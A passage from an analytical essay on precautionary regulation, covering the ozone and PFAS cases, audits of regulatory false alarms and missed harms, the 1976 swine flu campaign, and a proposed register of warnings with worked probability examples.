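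The duty to review a measure also works badly when monitoring cannot detect the harm. If there is a 20% chance that monitoring cannot detect it at all, the hypothetical product stays above the action threshold however many years pass without a report, so a review that only counts reports could never justify lifting a restriction. Reviewers should therefore first ask whether anyone has tested the monitoring, and the company is often the best party to pay for the test.

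### Ozone

The ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, is a standard case in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons* reports on early warnings. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators because they are non-toxic and hardly react with anything. In the early 1970s, James Lovelock found CFCs throughout the atmosphere and judged that they posed no conceivable hazard.

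In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained why there might be one. Because CFCs don't break down near the ground, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that the CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and natural variation would have hidden the small loss expected by then.

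The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. EPA's part of that ban was one of the agency's five restrictions under TSCA, so EPA could use the law before anyone had measured a harm if the mechanism was clear and substitutes were cheap. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and the forecasts became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated eventual ozone loss at about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

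By then a large seasonal loss of ozone had begun over Antarctica. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. Its software flagged values below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone, as possible errors but did not delete them, as a popular story claims it did. In 1984, NASA's scientists examined a cluster of flagged readings and compared them with measurements from the ground station at the South Pole. The station was reporting normal values of around 300 units, which later proved to be wrong.

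Flagging a single strange reading is sensible. Suppose the chance that ozone has really fallen as low as the reading is 1 in 1,000, and the instrument produces such a reading by mistake 1 time in 100. One low reading then has a 9% chance of being real. Two low readings with independent errors would have a 91% chance of being real. But readings from one satellite can share a fault, so NASA needed a second instrument to check them, and the one it chose was faulty.

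In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley, a research station with records going back to 1957. October ozone levels over the station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. They had checked their instrument against a second one on the ground. Satellite data soon confirmed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent.

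Nobody had predicted an ozone hole over Antarctica. The hole depends on reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which the 1974 theory had left out. Monitoring designed only to detect the expected harm, a slow loss of ozone across the globe, would have had the wrong target. Halley's long record helped because its staff had kept measuring ozone without a particular harm in mind.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs, and included regular scientific reviews. When they signed it, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the research flights that produced the strongest evidence against CFCs were still under way. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out the main CFCs completely by 1996. The treaty was therefore precautionary about the cause and about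 future skin cancers, but not about the loss of ozone itself, which three British scientists had already measured.

A chemical's persistence matters even if a regulator acts as soon as a harm comes to light, as the ozone case shows. Suppose companies release the same amount of a chemical every year for 30 years and then stop. If it decays at a constant rate, a longer-lasting chemical leaves a larger share of total exposure for the years after they stop.

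| Average lifetime of the chemical | Exposure still to come when releases stop | Time for the level to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 8 months |
| 10 years | 32% | 7 years |
| 100 years | 86% | 69 years |

One of the main CFCs lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066, nearly 80 years after the Montreal Protocol. Waiting to measure the harm from such a long-lived chemical means accepting most of it. The 1978 ban on CFCs in spray cans was justified for that reason, given how little it cost.

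### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals that repel water and grease. Many of them hardly break down in nature because the bond between carbon and fluorine is so strong. Companies began selling products made with them around 1950, including non-stick pans, stain-proof fabrics and, later, firefighting foam.

The first public clue came in 1968, when the toxicologist Donald Taves found an unexpected form of fluorine in human blood. In the mid-1970s Taves and colleagues suggested that it came from commercial products, but laboratories could not routinely measure individual PFAS in blood until the late 1990s. The American national health survey started testing for them in 1999 and found them in nearly everyone. By then people had been using PFAS for about 50 years, and for most of that time the public record could not have shown how widely they had spread.

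Manufacturers had evidence of exposure and possible harm in their own records. 3M, which made PFOS and PFOA, two of the most common PFAS, found high levels of fluorine in its workers' blood in the 1970s. In 1978, one of its PFOS studies ended early because all the monkeys died. DuPont, which used PFOA to make Teflon, learned in 1981 of a study in which PFOA seemed to harm the eyes of unborn rats, and in 1984 found PFOA in tap water near its West Virginia factory. EPA later accused DuPont of withholding such information, which TSCA required it to report, and DuPont settled for $16.5 million in 2005. 3M had told EPA in 1998 that PFOS was widespread in blood, and announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS.

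A lower standard of proof would not have helped EPA in the 1980s, because it did not have the companies' files. The monkey deaths, the persistence and the spread into blood and water would together probably have satisfied the *Pfizer* test. EPA lacked a reliable way to get the evidence. A rule issued in October 2023 now requires companies to report on the PFAS they have made or imported since 2011, but Bergeson (2026), in *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*, was still discussing the rule's status and possible next steps.

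Water testing began even later than blood testing. EPA first required it across the country in 2013–2015, when laboratories had to report PFOA only at 20 parts per trillion or more and PFOS only at 40. In 2024 EPA set the legal limit for each at 4 parts per trillion. A water company with 15 parts per trillion of PFOA, nearly four times the later limit, would have had no PFOA on record in the first survey.

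Evidence that PFOA harms people accumulated slowly. As part of a legal settlement, a panel of scientists studied about 69,000 people who lived near the West Virginia factory. By 2012 it had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as a cause of cancer in humans.

Restrictions now cover the best-known PFAS, though several are in dispute:

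| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global treaty on persistent pollutants | Has restricted PFOS since 2009 and listed PFOA for elimination in 2019, with exemptions |
| EU drinking water limits | Have applied since January 2026, to 20 PFAS added together or to all PFAS |
| US drinking water limits | Under challenge in court, with argument scheduled for 18 September 2026 |
| US duty to report and clean up PFOA and PFOS | Upheld by a federal appeals court on 18 August 2026 |
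| EU restriction of nearly all PFAS | Proposed by five European countries in 2023; ECHA aimed to finish its evaluation by the end of 2026 |

The August ruling depended on the wording of a law other than TSCA. That law lets EPA require clean-ups of substances that "may present substantial danger". Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* reports that the court rejected the industry's challenge to EPA's reading of that phrase, along with the argument that EPA should not have acted while the costs were uncertain. Less than a month later, EPA lost the methylene chloride case. The facts and the judges were different too, but an agency that only has to show that something "may" be dangerous has more room to act on incomplete evidence than one that must prove an unreasonable risk.

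The EU proposal would go furthest in treating persistence as a reason to act. Its five sponsors argue that nearly all PFAS either persist or break down into others that do, so levels will rise for as long as releases continue. They also argue that nobody can test thousands of chemicals one at a time. Experience with replacements supports their case. For example, DuPont replaced PFOA with a related chemical, GenX, which scientists then found in a North Carolina river that supplies drinking water.

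Opponents reply that persistence doesn't make a substance toxic, since glass and sand also last for centuries. Manufacturers make this argument most forcefully for fluoropolymers such as Teflon, whose molecules are too large to enter cells easily. These plastics also have uses in medical implants and chip factories. Supporters answer that making and disposing of them can release smaller PFAS.

Persistence increases the damage a harmful chemical does, but it does not make a chemical more likely to be harmful. Suppose two chemicals are equally toxic and remain equally available to people while they last, but one lasts 100 years and the other lasts one year. A year's releases of the persistent chemical will cause 100 times as much exposure. If the annual cost of restriction is the same for both, and a 2% probability of harm is enough to justify restricting the short-lived chemical, then 0.02%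 is enough for the persistent one. Restricting it still requires a reason to think the probability of harm is above 0.02%. Such a reason is easy to give for PFAS that resemble PFOA and reach drinking water, but harder to give for a solid plastic part inside a machine.

PFAS contamination is also less permanent in people than in the environment. Average PFOS levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 80% in the two decades after 3M's announcement, because people were taking in less and the body slowly gets rid of it. Contaminated groundwater can take far longer to recover. A regulator who calls PFAS "irreversible" should therefore specify what cannot be reversed, since a restriction can prevent much of the future exposure even after 50 years of use.

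To guard against a repeat of PFAS, a regulator could set conditions on a new persistent chemical with no evidence of toxicity. Before large-scale sales begin, it could require the manufacturer to supply a method for detecting the chemical in blood and water, and to pay for regular samples. This would cost far less than a ban and would reveal a build-up within years. The samples would not detect an illness, but the regulator would no longer have to wait for one to discover that nearly everyone had been exposed.

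## Checking past decisions for false alarms and missed harms

Advocates of precaution often cite cases such as ozone and PFAS, where governments acted late, while critics prefer to cite scares that came to nothing. Neither set of cases shows how often regulators make each mistake, because the people who chose the cases already knew how they had ended.

### What a fair audit would need

A fair audit would start from warnings that somebody listed before anyone knew which were right. For each one, the auditor would find out whether the regulator acted, what scientists later learned, and what the measure or the delay cost. Suppose an auditor does this for 200 warnings, all of them now settled:

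| | Harm was real | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator acted | 10 | 40 |
| Regulator did not act | 5 | 145 |

A critic could truthfully say that 80% of the measures were false alarms (40 of 50), and a defender could reply that regulators acted against only 22% of the harmless products (40 of 185). Regulators missed a third of the real harms (5 of 15), yet only 3% of the warnings they dismissed were correct (5 of 150).

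To judge the regulators, the auditor also needs to know the costs. In the earlier calculations, a measure cost 2 and prevented a loss of 100 if the harm was real. On those figures, the 50 measures cost 100 in total and prevented losses of 1,000, so they were worthwhile even though four in five were unnecessary.

A regulator with an action threshold of 2% should expect most of its restrictions to be false alarms. If it restricts 100 products that each have a 3.6% probability of harm, about 96 will be harmless, but the restrictions will still prevent expected losses of 360 at a cost of 200. A regulator with almost no false alarms is probably waiting for near certainty before it acts.

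Real cases are harder to sort than these because, as the National Academies point out, problems are seldom simply "dangerous" or "safe". A measure against a real but tiny risk may cost more than it is worth, and a simple count of false alarms would not include it.

### The Late Lessons reports

The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of case studies on early warnings. In the first, *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) asked experts on 14 hazards when the first warnings came, how people used them, and what the results cost. Most of the hazards, which included asbestos, overfishing and DES, were already notorious.

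The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reports that the editors chose the second set of cases with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The authors had all studied their cases extensively, which helped with the detail, but people who have spent years studying a hazard may be less neutral about it than others.

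The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that five of 34 case studies describe precautionary action. Examples include the European ban on hormones in cattle feed and France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* concludes from the 2001 cases that regulators should respond to ignorance as well as to risk. Sometimes the information exists but never reaches decision-makers, as with the PFAS manufacturers' files, and better communication can fix that. When nobody has the information, as with the effects of DES on the next generation, the remedies are research and a wider choice of technologies. Regulators can also screen out chemicals that persist and build up in living things, which would make future surprises smaller even if nobody can predict them.

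Another lesson is the need for long-term monitoring. The chapter's clearest example is Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, which was new in cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this did not start until 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie from sheep, a favoured explanation for BSE, did not start until 1996. By 2001, nobody had surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food chain. Yet the government kept citing the absence of evidence. Because nobody was looking, that absence was about as likely if the harm existed as if it did not (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it was no reason for reassurance.

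The agency also tells governments to find and reduce blind spots in scientific knowledge. These gaps persist partly because little research funding goes to studying hazards. *More or less precaution?* reports that over two decades the EU spent about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their hazards.

These lessons seem sound, but the cases cannot show how often regulators miss harms. Suppose regulators dismissed 20 warnings in one country and 1,400 in another, and 14 were right in each. A book about the 14 missed harms would read the same in both countries, although a dismissed warning had a 70% chance of being right in the first and a 1% chance in the second. Finding an early warning in every case therefore doesn't show that most warnings come true. The collection also omits any harm that nobody has discovered yet.

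### The search for false alarms

While preparing the 2001 volume, the agency asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but found none suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions two candidates for later study: dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea, and Y2K, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then searched much more widely for alleged false alarms. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases. Most came from a handful of books, mainly by critics of regulation.

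A case counted as a false alarm if the authorities had taken a regulatory measure against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence means 67–95% on a scale borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as measures, but further research and official lists of worrying chemicals did not. The team checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, and read journal articles only where neither existed.

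Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, list all 88 with their classifications.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Unresolved ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
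| Risk too narrowly defined | 7 | Nuclear power, if the critic considers accidents but not waste |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The critics' lists were unreliable because they included the destruction of the ozone layer and the heart valve damage caused by appetite suppressants related to benfluorex.

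The artificial sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American law required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism probably does not apply to people. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and pests. In 1968, the FDA withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It did not begin approving new uses until the 1980s, by which time international reviews had found irradiated food safe for consumers.

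The other two cases are odd examples of precaution because neither involved restricting a suspect product. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. The swine flu campaign of 1976 was a mass vaccination. So only two of the four cases resemble the decision about the hypothetical product.

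### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919. As far as anyone knew, every new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, about 200 million people.

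About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the campaign in December. By then it had received reports of 107 cases of the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. The disorder affected 1 in 100,000–200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than 1 in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would be followed by 200 to 400 cases, most of them caused by the vaccine. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

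Hansen and Tickner put federal spending on the campaign at over $100 million and state and local spending at $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation, and legal and administrative costs probably brought the cost of the lawsuits to about $100 million. The total is roughly $225 million, plus the injuries and deaths. In return, the country gained a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

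The decision to vaccinate may have been right even though the alarm was false. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the planned $135 million was worth spending if the probability of a pandemic was above about 4% (for a loss like that of 1957) or 7% (for one like that of 1968). At the eventual cost of $225 million, the thresholds would have been about 6% and 12%. Hansen and Tickner also think that, even in hindsight, it is far from obvious that mass vaccination was the wrong choice.

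Storing the vaccine may have been a better option. One member of the vaccination advisory committee suggested making it and holding it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. That would have let officials decide later whether to vaccinate, and spared people the side effects in the meantime. Officials feared that distribution would take too long, and they had some reason to, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. But the committee never properly discussed the idea. Results also became available from a British study in which six volunteers received the virus and only four fell ill, all mildly.

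### Cox's criticism

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms are no reasonable argument against future precaution. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), a response published the same year, called the audit an excellent idea but rejected its criteria. Cox argues that the criteria label highly uncertain risks as "real" even if nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, Hansen and colleagues treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as established causes. They also counted a company's contamination of its own product (apparently the benzene found in Perrier water) as evidence of a real risk. Cox says an auditor using such criteria could miss false alarms.

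In 2013, Hansen and Tickner accepted that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and said they had made their judgements as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the exercise. Given the number of cases, they remained confident that genuine false alarms are rare in the literature. Publishing the list is a good answer to the complaint that their judgements are subjective, but it doesn't answer the complaint that their criteria are biased in one direction, since having more cases would not correct that bias.

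Cox's point about the definitions seems right, whether or not he is right about individual cases. A case counted as a real risk if there was a hazard and people were exposed to it, whether or not the exposure was large enough to matter. It counted as a false alarm only if scientists were highly confident that the risk did not exist, and they rarely reach such confidence. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

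False alarms therefore also have a probability of being detected. If regulators act against several harmless activities and scientists eventually become highly confident that a quarter of them were harmless, four accepted false alarms would imply about 16 in total. The other 12 would probably be among the unresolved cases.

### How the unresolved cases change the rate

| Treatment of the 88 cases | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
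|---|---|---|---|
| All cases as classified | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Leave out unresolved cases | 4 | 56 | 7.1% |
| Leave out unresolved and unregulated cases | 4 | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compare only real risks and false alarms | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| Count half the unresolved cases as false alarms | 20 | 88 | 23% |
| Count all the unresolved cases as false alarms | 36 | 88 | 41% |

Manski's method of partial identification would give the range from 4.5% to 41% if every other classification were correct. The top of the range is probably too high, because some of the unresolved alarms will prove right and regulators may not have acted on others. But if Cox is right about the cases labelled "real", the true figure could exceed 41%.

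These percentages describe a list of accusations, so they don't measure how often precautionary measures turn out to be unnecessary. Calculating that rate would require a list of the measures themselves, including any needless restrictions that no critic wrote about. The 4.5% is closer to a success rate for the critics, who were clearly right in four cases out of 88. Hansen and Tickner's claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms has the same weakness, because the two counts come from separate collections that different people chose for different reasons.

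Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a fair audit by using cases someone else had chosen. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he took 31 public controversies from 1948–1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. With decades of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. The 42% includes mistaken warnings whether or not a regulator acted on them, so it is not comparable with the 4.5%. Because Lawless chose public controversies, his list also omits warnings that attracted little attention.

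The two audits also classify some cases differently. The review of Mazur's book describes the 1959 scare over a weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as unresolved. An audit's result can therefore depend on how long the auditor is willing to leave a case open.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated the valid warnings from the mistaken ones when they were first raised. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government officials or campaign groups, and more often appeared when other health scares were not in the news. The amount of media attention made no difference. Because the study covered only 31 cases, a regulator could use these patterns to adjust a prior probability slightly but shouldn't rely on them to dismiss a warning.

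Classifications also go out of date. In the 2013 list, the claim that Teflon causes health problems is unresolved. In 2023, PFOA, a chemical once used to make Teflon, was classified as a cause of cancer. That makes PFOA a real risk but does not show that a finished Teflon pan is dangerous, so an auditor would now have to treat the chemical and the pan as separate cases.

Mobile phones show why an auditor should also record the length of follow-up. By 2013, most reviews had concluded that phones probably posed no health hazard over less than ten years of use, but several expert bodies said there was too little information about longer use. A few studies had found slightly more of certain brain tumours among long-term users. If further follow-up gave high confidence that there was no risk, the case would count against precaution as a false alarm in countries that had imposed restrictions, but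 not in countries that had only given advice, where it would be an unregulated alarm.

### When a measure works

A successful precaution prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Before the year 2000, organisations around the world repaired computers that might have misread the date, and few serious failures followed. This could be because the repairs worked or because the danger was exaggerated. The lack of failures doesn't show which explanation is right unless an auditor can compare organisations that made the repairs with similar ones that didn't.

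Suppose the regulator had banned the hypothetical product at the start, when its probability of harm was 10%. The following year would have brought no injuries whether or not the product was harmful, so the probability would still be 10%. If the regulator had let a fifth of the users keep the product, a year with no reported injuries would have lowered the probability to 7.2%. With no restriction, such a year would have lowered it to 1.8%.

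The stricter a precautionary measure is, the harder it is to discover that it was unnecessary. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label, so researchers could keep studying people who used it. If regulators ban a new product, there may be no users to study. If they do nothing, people stay exposed and any detectable injury will eventually appear. This is one reason to expect auditors to find fewer false alarms than missed harms. The paper *Late lessons from early warnings: towards precaution and realism in research and policy* gives two other reasons for the imbalance: a bias in the methods of health and environmental science, and the power of short-term economic and political interests. Missed harms really are more common if those two reasons explain the imbalance, but they may not be if it arises because false alarms are harder to expose. The published cases can't show which explanation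 matters more.

Auditors have some ways around the problem. They can compare countries that acted at different times, as the United States and European countries did over DES. They can follow people who used a product before a ban, which works well for diseases that develop slowly. Laboratory research can also show that a suspected mechanism does not operate in humans. In the swine flu case, the United States could be compared with the rest of the world. If the virus had caused epidemics abroad but not in the United States, the vaccination campaign would have looked like a success.

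### A record that allows a later audit

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by recording each warning when it arrives. The record for the hypothetical product might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Warning and its source | A related product caused the same injury |
| Suspected harm | 1 injury a year per 10,000 users |
| Prior probability | 10%, based on the related product |
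| State of the monitoring | 83.5% surveillance sensitivity if it works; 20% chance of structural blindness |
| Probability after one silent year | 3.6% |
| Decision | Restrict, because the action threshold is 2% |
| Expected costs | 2 for the restriction; 100 if a harmful product stays on sale |
| Result that would settle the case | A search of hospital records that could detect the suspected injury rate |
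| Comparison group | Users in a neighbouring country that has not restricted the product |
| Review | In two years, by people who did not make the decision |

The regulator should set the entries in advance, especially the result that would settle the case. Otherwise officials who imposed a restriction could keep calling the risk unresolved, and the company could call it disproved after one small study. The regulator should date any later changes and keep the original entry visible.

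Estimating both costs at the start matters because one is much easier to see. Harremoës and colleagues note that prevention usually has tangible, immediate costs that fall on identifiable people, while the costs of failing to act are usually more diffuse and come later. False alarms also have diffuse costs. Mazur's publisher lists needless fear and a loss of credibility that makes the next risk harder to handle.

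The register has to include warnings on which the regulator took no action, or a later auditor will again have only the famous cases. Nobody would look again at most dismissed warnings, so the regulator should thoroughly investigate a random sample of them. Suppose it has dismissed 1,000 warnings, investigates 50, and finds that two were right. The best estimate is then 40 missed harms among the 1,000, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 137. This estimate is imprecise, but famous cases alone can't show how often the regulator misses harms.

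The regulator could check its restrictions in a similar way, by choosing some at random and paying for the study that would settle each case. It could also use the results to check its probability estimates. If it had given each of 500 warnings a 3.6% chance of being right, about 18 of them should prove right. If it estimated from the random checks that 60 were right, it would have been underestimating the danger and should raise its later estimates.

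Some harms give no warning, so they would never enter the register. To estimate how common they are, the regulator would have to draw a second random sample, from products that nobody suspects, and examine it as thoroughly as the first. This would be expensive and would usually find nothing, but it would have a real chance of finding harms the register had missed.
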